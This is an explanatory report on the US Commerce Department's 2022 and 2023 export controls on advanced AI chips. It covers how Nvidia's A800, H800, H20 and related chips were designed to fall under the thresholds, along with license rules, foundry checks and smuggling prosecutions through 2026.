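# The October 2023 US Rule on AI Chip Exports and the Nvidia A800 and H800

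## The 2022 rule and the chips that stayed under it

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on them (the 2022 rule). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, then sold two chips in China, the A800 and the H800, that the rule did not cover but that computed as fast as the chips it did. On October 17, 2023, BIS released a revision (the 2023 rule) that covered both chips and extended the controls to more than 40 additional countries.

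### Export licenses and the purpose of the controls

An export license is a government permit to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a control list that describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics. A company whose product matches an entry on the list must apply to BIS before shipping it to any of the destinations restricted for that entry.

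The 2022 rule added an entry called 3A090 for advanced computing chips, and a related entry for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a license to send either to China, and BIS announced that it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could show why it should approve them. Chips that fell under 3A090 were therefore nearly banned from sale to China. The rule also covered certain foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so companies could not avoid it simply by having their chips made abroad, as Nvidia does with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

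In the text of the 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decision-making and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track and surveil its citizens. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS put more weight on frontier AI, the most capable models at the time. It listed automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks among the military uses it feared.

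The controls applied to all of China, not only to military buyers. China pursues a policy of "military-civil fusion", which brings civilian research and the defense industry together. In explaining its controls on chipmaking, BIS argued that this policy makes it hard for exporters to tell where a product will end up. The same difficulty arises with AI chips, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. BIS also did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with ordinary trade, so it needed a technical threshold to separate the chips that could train frontier models from the far larger number that could not.

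### Why training depends on the links between chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and nearly all of the work is multiplying matrices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work better than a computer's general-purpose processor because they run thousands of small calculations in parallel. AI work also tolerates less precise arithmetic. Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, whereas AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, which is faster and takes less memory.

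A single GPU has far too little memory to train a large AI model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight times the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800, and training needs a good deal more memory besides. Companies therefore split the model and its training data across many chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the largest clusters, at firms such as Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance, have tens or even hundreds of thousands of processors.

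Chips that share a calculation must keep passing each other intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Nvidia (2020) told customers in the data sheet for its A100 servers that "scaling applications across multiple GPUs requires extremely fast movement of data." A chip's interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It differs from memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own attached memory.

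The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical training cluster, in which the eight GPUs in each server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link, and the servers communicate over a slower network called InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much link speed can limit a finished model that is answering users. With connections of 50 GB/s between chips, the time spent moving data caps output at about 67 tokens (word fragments) per second. At 900 GB/s, the cap rises to about 1,200. Real systems stay below these theoretical limits, but the difference shows why a regulator might look at the links as well as the processor.

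### The two-part test

Under BIS's 2022 rule, 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached both a limit on interconnect bandwidth and a limit on computing performance.

BIS set the interconnect limit at 600 GB/s, the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding traffic with the chip's own working memory. A chip that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s also counted as reaching the limit, so a seller could not comply by adding a software lock that the buyer could later remove.

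The performance limit was 4,800, on a scale that needs a little arithmetic:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

BIS gave two examples that land exactly on the line: 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 600 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying by the number of bits puts them on one scale, since an AI chip typically doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long. If a chip scored differently at different lengths, the highest score counted. (The 2023 rule keeps nearly the same measure under the name total processing performance, or TPP.)

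Chip makers often advertise a speed that holds only for "sparse" matrices, in which at least half of the entries are zero and the chip can skip them. That figure is usually double the ordinary, "dense" figure, which BIS told exporters to use. BIS also based the test on the highest values the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so Nvidia's data sheets are the right source for the numbers.

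BIS presumably paired the two limits to control chips for large clusters but not powerful chips that work mostly alone. But because a chip had to reach both limits to need a license under 3A090, one with links of 599 GB/s needed none, however fast it computed.

### The A800 and H800 in numbers

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both conditions of the test. Nvidia lists 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second in the chip's data sheet, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, which is 4 percent over the performance limit. The chip has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and another 64 GB/s through PCIe, the standard slot connection inside a computer.

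The A800 has the same design as the A100 but a slower NVLink connection, which runs at 400 GB/s. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version lists a peak of 623.8 trillion operations per second, which matches the A100's figure of 624 for sparse matrices. The peak for dense matrices is half that, 311.9.

The H100, the next generation, comes both as a PCIe card and as a module for eight-GPU servers. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 card can be compared directly with those for the H800 card, which appear in a Lenovo Press product guide. The table lists the four products. The performance scores and bandwidth totals are calculated from the published figures.

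| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second | Performance score (limit 4,800) | NVLink plus PCIe (limit 600 GB/s) | Covered by 3A090 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB card | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
| A800, 40 GB card | 311.9 trillion | 4,990 | 400 + 64 = 464 | No |
| H100, 80 GB card | 756.5 trillion | 12,104 | 600 + 128 = 728 | Yes |
| H800, 80 GB card | 756.5 trillion | 12,104 | 400 + 128 = 528 | No |

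The server module lost more bandwidth. Nvidia rates the H100 module at 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and Zhao and colleagues report that the H800 version had 400 GB/s, a cut of more than half. The module version matters most for training because servers use eight of them together.

Nvidia had a clear reason to slow the links between chips and leave the processor alone. Slowing the A100's processor by only 4 percent would also have taken the chip out of 3A090, but getting the H100 under 4,800 would have meant giving up 60 percent of the computing performance on the card and about 70 percent on the server module. Narrowing NVLink did not reduce AI computing performance, and the same change would have worked for any faster chip that followed.

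The H800 card also kept the H100 card's 80 gigabytes of memory and memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. The only other reduction was in 64-bit arithmetic, from 26 trillion operations per second on the H100 card to 0.8 trillion on the H800 card. 3A090 did not require this cut. A likely reason for it is a separate part of the 2022 rule, which restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers and defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit speed. The cut hardly matters for AI training. Del Sozzo and colleagues regard the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the controlled chips apart from these reductions.

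### What the narrower link cost

Sending a given amount of data over NVLink takes 2.25 times as long at the H800's 400 GB/s as at the H100's 900 GB/s. Training slows by much less, because the chips spend only part of their time waiting for NVLink. If the wait takes up 20 percent of each training step on H100 modules, it grows to 45 percent of the original step time on H800 modules, making the step 25 percent longer. If the wait takes up 5 percent, the step becomes about 6 percent longer. The delay can shrink to almost nothing if engineers arrange the work so that data moves while the chips are computing.

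The size of the penalty therefore depends on how a company divides up its model. The penalty is largest for tensor parallelism, in which several chips each hold a slice of the same layer and must combine their partial results at every layer before any can continue. It is smaller for pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. It is also smaller for data parallelism, in which groups of chips process different batches of training data and then pool their corrections to the parameters.

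DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, is the best-documented case. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training and used the other methods. To make this possible, they reduced the memory each chip needed, scheduled communication to overlap with computation, and wrote their own software for moving data between servers. The effect of the cut on DeepSeek was therefore largely extra engineering work. But this was one skilled team, and a company with ordinary software may well have lost more speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also calls tensor parallelism "costly", which suggests that giving it up had some benefit.

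The cut also left the connections between servers unchanged, and these were already slower than the links between chips within a server. A 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection, the kind Zhao and colleagues assume in their calculations, carries 50 GB/s in each direction, while the H800's reduced NVLink still carries about 200. The H800 card kept the full PCIe speed of its H100 counterpart for reaching the network. The cut had even less effect on running a finished model that fits on one chip or a few, because the usual bottleneck there is memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had not changed.

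### Legal sales and a new rule

Selling the A800 and H800 to China was legal under the 2022 rule. The two chips fell under a lower entry on the control list, which required a license for exports to a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea, but not to China. Exporters still needed a license to supply a Chinese supercomputer project or a company on the Entity List, BIS's register of organizations that exporters need a license to supply, even with goods others can buy without one. Other Chinese companies could order as many chips as they liked. Lenovo advertised the H800 for China, Hong Kong and Macau, and noted that the H100 was not for sale there.

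Nvidia complied with the published rule by designing chips to meet its limits, and it kept its Chinese customers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the chips as "legally developed" to stay below the thresholds. Nvidia can fairly be criticized for defeating the rule's evident purpose, but BIS had chosen to state that purpose as two numerical limits, and exporters need to know in advance what they may ship.

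After studying the controls for a year, drawing on press reports, public comments and intelligence, BIS concluded that certain chips outside 3A090 could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The data sheets for the A800 and H800 support this conclusion. They list the same computing performance and memory as the A100 and H100, with a slower link between chips, which good engineers could largely work around. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, presented the 2023 change as a repair to the existing policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, she said the goal was still to limit China's access to chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI.

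BIS announced the 2023 rule in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The rule dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test and relied on computing performance and a new measure of performance per unit of chip area. Lenovo had withdrawn the H800 from sale by October 31, before the rule's effective date of November 17.

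Two other measures came out on the same day. One extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to more types of machine and to 21 more countries, so that China could not make the chips it could no longer buy. The other added 13 Chinese entities, including the GPU designers Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List, so any foundry would need a license from BIS before making chips for them.

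## How the 2023 rule tests a chip, and what Nvidia designed to pass

With the interconnect limit gone, BIS has exporters classify a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. These three criteria determine whether 3A090 covers the chip and, if so, which of its two tiers applies.

The revised 3A090 has no limit on interconnect transfer rate, although one passage in the 2023 rule's preamble suggests that it does. Replying to a comment about the old limit under Topic 21, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The passage looks like a drafting error, and exporters have to apply the text of the entry rather than the preamble. A transfer-rate limit remains only in the lower entry that used to cover the A800 and H800, where it is 150 GB/s. *Wafer Wars*, an analysis by the semiconductor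 research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the change as the complete removal of the bandwidth limit.

### Total processing performance

The technical notes to 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which a chip does repeatedly to multiply matrices. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed in the data sheet. If the two multiplied numbers differ in bit length, the formula uses the longer one. BIS included these details because commenters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry has no consistent definition.

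As before, exporters use the speed for dense matrices and take the highest result across all bit lengths. For the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* lists 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of 2,368.

The exporter then adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the integrated circuit, a term that US export regulations define broadly. According to CSET, the total covers everything up to and including a whole circuit board, so a company cannot escape the limit by mounting several weaker chips on one board. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each on the same board count as 4,800. Servers fall under the entry for computers, which depends on whether any one integrated circuit inside reaches the limit, so the TPPs of eight separate H20 modules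 in a server are not added together.

### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would have left an obvious gap. A buyer could put those three chips on three separate boards, connect them with links of any speed, and have the computing performance of a controlled chip. BIS described this workaround as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips." Lowering the limit to 1,600 for everything would have closed the gap, but CSET points out that it would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data center chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS instead applied the lower limit only to chips that also score high on a second measure:

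performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area covers logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are typical of manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or below. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) instructs exporters to count the whole logic die, including its built-in fast memory (cache). If logic is stacked on logic, every level counts, but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory are excluded.

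More area lowers a chip's performance density, so if memory stacks or dies made on old processes counted, a designer could get under the limit by adding cheap silicon. Cache on the logic die does count, so adding cache remains one way to lower a chip's density while making the chip more useful.

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is controlled if its density is 3.2 or higher, so it needs more than 500 square millimeters of logic to stay below that limit. Three such chips have a combined TPP of 4,800 and need more than 1,500 square millimeters. The H800 card reaches a TPP of 12,104 with a single 814-square-millimeter die. Buyers can still assemble a large cluster from chips that meet the density limit, but they pay for much more silicon and probably much more electricity.

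Density also separates old chips from new ones. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 815 square millimeters. Its TPP of 2,000 is well above the 1,600 threshold, but its density is about 2.5, so 3A090 does not cover it.

### The tiers and the data center criterion

3A090.a, the stricter tier, covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. 3A090.b, the lighter tier, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to under 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to under 5.92. For data center chips, the two definitions combine as follows.

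| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The notification exception covers data center chips in 3A090.b but not those in 3A090.a. It lets an exporter ship to China after notifying BIS, if BIS does not object.

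Other chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090, whatever their density. Those at 4,800 or above fall under 3A090.a but still qualify for the notification exception. BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more gaming products as ordinary graphics chips improved.

A chip counts as a data center chip if its maker either designed or marketed it for that use, so a chip designed for data centers counts even if it is not marketed for them. In a November 2023 briefing reproduced in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, said BIS expected manufacturers to know whether they had designed or marketed a product for data centers, but that its technical characteristics could settle the matter regardless of the marketing. CSET gives a high-bandwidth connection socket as an example of a feature that suggests a chip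 was designed for data centers. Exporters in doubt could ask BIS to classify the product. This criterion is the least precise part of the test, and BIS asked for comments on how to define it better.

The test also applies to other companies' chips and to chips that aren't GPUs. SemiAnalysis lists Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300 among the chips the test blocks. According to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, the wording covers general-purpose processors (CPUs) that exceed the thresholds, whether or not BIS intended this.

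### Eight Nvidia chips under the test

On November 9, about three weeks after BIS released the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new data center chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. The company also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, the RTX 4090D. The table compares these four with four products that the rule covered. The TPP and density figures are calculated from dense speeds and published die areas, and the speeds for the H20, L20 and L2 come from specifications that circulated in November 2023.

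| Chip | Data center chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 card | Yes | 311.9 trillion, 16-bit | 4,990 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H800 card | Yes | 756.5 trillion, 16-bit | 12,104 | 814 | 14.9 | 3A090.a |
| L40S | Yes | 733 trillion, 8-bit | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | No | 660.6 trillion, 8-bit | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with notification exception |
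| H20 | Yes | 296 trillion, 8-bit | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Not covered |
| L20 | Yes | 239 trillion, 8-bit | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Not covered |
| L2 | Yes | 193 trillion, 8-bit | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Not covered |
| RTX 4090D | No | 588.4 trillion, 8-bit | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Not covered |

Each of the four new products is just under a different limit. The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the point at which a chip of its density would enter 3A090.b. The L20 has a smaller die, so it is constrained by density, which is 2 percent below the limit of 3.2. At the L2's density, a chip enters 3A090.b at a TPP of 1,600, and the L2's TPP is 3.5 percent below that. The RTX 4090D, as a gaming card, only has to stay below a TPP of 4,800, and it is 2 percent under. Patel and colleagues described the new data center chips as "perfectly straddling the line."

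The new test required much larger performance cuts for compliance than the old one. A 4 percent cut would have taken the A100 outside the controls in 2022, but under the 2023 rule it would only have moved the chip to 3A090.b. Avoiding 3A090 entirely would have required a cut of more than half. The H20 uses the same GH100 die as the H100 but has only 15 percent of the computing performance of the H100 server module, whose TPP is about 15,800.

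Nvidia had a reason to keep using such a large die for such a slow chip, because silicon that it has switched off still counts toward the die area and so lowers the performance density. The H20 has 41% fewer cores than the top H100 configuration, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. The missing cores explain only part of the drop in performance, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix arithmetic in the remaining cores.

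The data center criterion oddly allows a gaming card more performance than a data center card with the same die. The L20 and the RTX 4090D both use AD102, and neither falls under 3A090, but the 4090D has about two and a half times the TPP. It also has half the L20's memory, 24 gigabytes against 48, and is less convenient to install in servers. These are drawbacks for training a large model, but the card can still be used for AI.

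### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Both scores measure arithmetic, and the 2023 rule has no limit on memory bandwidth, the usual bottleneck when a model generates text. The H20 reads its 96 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100 server module's 3.35.

A chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for this, which caps its output at about 57 tokens per second. It needs less than half a millisecond for the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter. The H100 module does the arithmetic almost seven times as fast but needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters, so its cap is about 48 tokens per second. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster at this task. Patel and colleagues put its advantage in running language models at over 20 percent.

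That advantage holds only for some workloads. A chip serving many users can read the parameters once for the whole batch, but the arithmetic grows with every user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The calculation leaves out the memory bandwidth that each user's conversation takes up, and including it would help the H20. Long prompts also favor the H100, because a chip can process many of their tokens each time it reads the parameters.

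The H20's TPP and density are close to those of the V100 from 2017, but the V100 reads its memory at 0.9 terabytes per second, less than a quarter of the H20's rate. The test does not measure memory speed, which matters most for generating text.

In training, however, processing speed is usually the bottleneck, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 module, and they would cost about $80,000 at the $12,000 apiece that Wccftech reported. The H20s are easy to connect, though, because BIS had dropped the interconnect limit. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* reported that the H20 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the same as the H100 module and more than twice that of the H800.

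### A bandwidth limit or a simpler test

BIS wrote the rule mainly to restrict the training of frontier models, and the H20 was much weaker for training than the H800. Critics reply that running models has since become part of building them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that developers now use chips like the H20 to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they generate more text before answering. On this view, a chip that is good at generating text helps a developer build a frontier model even if it is poor at conventional training.

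The obvious remedy is a limit on memory bandwidth that applies regardless of a chip's TPP. If the rule restricted only chips that exceeded both a bandwidth limit and a TPP limit, as with the paired conditions of 2022, the H20 would still pass because its TPP is below the limit.

The argument against adding a limit is that it would make the rule harder for exporters to understand. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of experts could follow it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed about the size of the group but said it had simplified the calculations. It had considered publishing a practical guide for makers of programmable chips but decided a simpler calculation was better.

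Simplicity is a good reason to have few limits, but not a strong reason to leave out memory bandwidth, which is a single figure that manufacturers print in their data sheets. Density is harder to establish because exporters need the die area, which the manufacturer may not publish. CSET could not find the die area for some of the chips it analyzed, and BIS offers to contact the designer when an exporter filing a notification does not know the density. In January 2026, BIS published a rule that uses total memory bandwidth, alongside TPP, to decide which license applications for China get case-by-case review. A harder objection to answer is that Nvidia could design chips just under any bandwidth limit, but those chips would at least generate text more slowly.

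### Chips that cannot join large clusters

All of these limits apply to individual chips. In the November 2023 briefing, Kendler acknowledged that developers could also reach the capabilities that worried BIS by networking many chips together. To address this, the 2023 rule asked for comments on whether BIS should exempt powerful chips if their makers built them so that buyers could not combine them in large numbers.

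In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell a set of up to, say, 256 AI chips that exchange data freely with each other but can communicate outside the set at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, using private keys stored in tamperproof hardware on each chip, so that a buyer could not add chips from another set. Customers could still train small and medium-sized models.

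The proposed limit is far stricter than the 600 GB/s of the 2022 rule. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed eight sets of 256 chips. At 1 GB/s, sending even one byte for each of the model's parameters out of a set would take about 11 minutes. Developers normally pool corrections after every training step, and steps are often less than a minute apart. They could synchronize less often or compress the data, so the cap would slow large-scale training without making it impossible. The cap would also depend on hardware that could withstand tampering by a well-funded owner with physical possession of the chips. BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, along with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand.

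## Which shipments need a license, and how the rule is enforced

After classifying a chip, an exporter must establish where it is going and who owns the buyer. Anyone who later ships the chip from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new owner within a foreign country, must establish the same things. BIS has changed the rules on destinations and ownership several times since 2023, but in November 2026 it restored the 2023 country lists and based its newest controls on them.

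### Countries and buyers

For advanced chips, BIS's lettered country groups divide the world into three parts. The first is China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, plus Macau. BIS counted 22 embargoed countries in its October 2023 press release. The second is a set of countries that raise national security or missile concerns for the United States, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Pakistan. The third is everywhere else. BIS lists Israel and Cyprus among the countries of concern, but they belong to the third part because it also lists them among friendly countries.

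CSET counts 44 countries in the first two parts, not including Macau. The 2022 rule had covered only China and Macau, so the 2023 rule added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS said it added them because of reports that restricted chips were reaching China through third countries.

Whether a shipment of data center chips in 3A090.a, the stricter tier, needs a license depends on the destination and on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

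| Destination | Buyer with headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Any other buyer |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other embargoed countries | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the other added countries | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of approval |
| Everywhere else | License needed, case-by-case review | No license needed |

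CSET works through several cases using Nvidia's H100, a 3A090.a chip. BIS would probably refuse a license to send H100s to any buyer in China, or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. A shipment to a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud also needs a license, but BIS would probably grant it, and the application mainly gives BIS a record of where the chips went. If the buyer is a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese internet company, BIS decides case by case. A shipment to a German company with no such parent doesn't need a license.

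The Alibaba and Tencent cases depend on the headquarters rule. BIS wrote it to keep Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad and training their models there. According to CSET, BIS had never used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. The rule applies if a company headquartered in China takes any part in the transaction, including as an intermediary or the final user.

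Outside the 44 countries and Macau, an exporter needs the license only if it has "knowledge" that such a company is involved. Export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that a violation is likely, and it treats what one employee knows as known to the whole firm. Even so, how well the rule works depends on the exporter's information about its customer.

### The notification exception

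The notification exception, formally License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, requires an exporter of 3A090.b chips or the fastest gaming cards to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China or another embargoed country. The government decides in that time whether the shipment may go ahead or needs a license. CSET compares the procedure to an expedited license and notes that the standard of review was unknown, so a seller of RTX 4090 gaming cards could expect a quick answer but had little basis for predicting what it would be.

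The exporter doesn't have to notify BIS about shipments to other countries, even when the buyer is Chinese. In CSET's examples, an RTX 4090 can go without a license to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in the United Kingdom. The headquarters rule therefore has no practical effect on these chips, and a Chinese company can buy them through its offices in those countries without the notice to BIS that a shipment to China would require.

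### Chips made abroad and checks by foundries

BIS applies the same country lists to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, under what it calls a foreign direct product rule. An H100 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Saudi Arabia needs the same license as one shipped from California. This authority had covered advanced chips bound for China and Macau, and the 2023 rule extended it to all 44 countries.

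Chinese firms also design their own chips and send the design files to foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others. A firm headquartered in China needs a BIS license to send the design of a controlled chip to a foundry anywhere in the world if it used American design software. A foundry that makes the chip from an unlicensed file can become part of the violation. But foundries have no technology for checking a file against the limits on TPP and performance density, according to CSET, and they mostly rely on figures from the customer.

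BIS gave foundries a rough warning sign based on a chip's design. If a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry must investigate further, for instance by questioning the customer or analyzing the product. It may still take the order if it resolves its suspicions. This warning sign will miss some controlled chips. For example, Nvidia's L40S falls under 3A090.a but uses ordinary graphics memory, so a similar Chinese design would not trigger it.

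A later measure, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data center chip until it can show otherwise, unless BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer. In November 2026, BIS allowed fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

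### Effective dates and the objections of industry

The rule took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS's press release gave the date as November 16, but the law is the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which has November 17. The difference hardly mattered for Nvidia, which reported in a securities filing that October that the rule applied to its chips immediately. Lenovo withdrew the H800 by the end of that month, which fits Nvidia's account.

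In comments on the 2022 rule, some companies asked for a longer delay before new controls take effect, arguing that it would reduce confusion and help firms comply. BIS agreed that it would, but said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. That is a strong reason to act quickly, and it applies at least as well to finished chips, which a buyer can use as soon as they arrive.

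Other commenters wanted BIS to publish its rules as proposals and consult industry first. BIS answered that it had consulted its technical advisory committees in 2022 but could not wait for a full round of comments, and that it had since worked with the committees on the new limits in 3A090. One commenter estimated that companies would have to check tens of millions of parts, software products and other items. BIS responded by replacing a catch-all clause with specific paragraphs in nine control list entries. The clause had covered any item on the list that performed as well as a controlled chip.

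A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take over the sales that American companies lost. BIS did not dispute the prediction, but said it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had tried to keep these ones narrow.

### How chips get past the rule

A license requirement stops a sale only if the exporter, or BIS, finds out who will really use the chips. In the smuggling cases US prosecutors have brought, the declared buyer was typically a legitimate-looking company outside China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes intermediaries, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. Nvidia has repeatedly said it follows the export rules and cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves the company's authorized channels.

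The largest of these cases concerns servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS released the rule and about two and a half years before the charges.

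The co-founder denies the charges, Tom's Hardware reported. Ron Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, identifies the chips as H200s and B200s, both newer than the H100, and reports that the co-founder's trial is set for March 2027. Patel also reports that investigators obtained surveillance footage allegedly showing preparations to deceive inspectors with substitute hardware. If so, an inspector who counted servers and read their labels could have passed a site that no longer had the real chips.

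In a second case, which is at an earlier stage, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on October 1, 2026. The three-count indictment alleges that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers with controlled GPUs to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

No charges have been reported in the investigation of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. According to a joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check, a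 visit to verify where controlled goods are and who is using them, and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

Reports differ on why the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed inquiry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a *New York Times* report that the department stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, and found no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11. Both accounts could be true. In their statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments complained of inaccurate reporting but did not mention a lawyer. Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted investigators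 and set a December 1 deadline for an answer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

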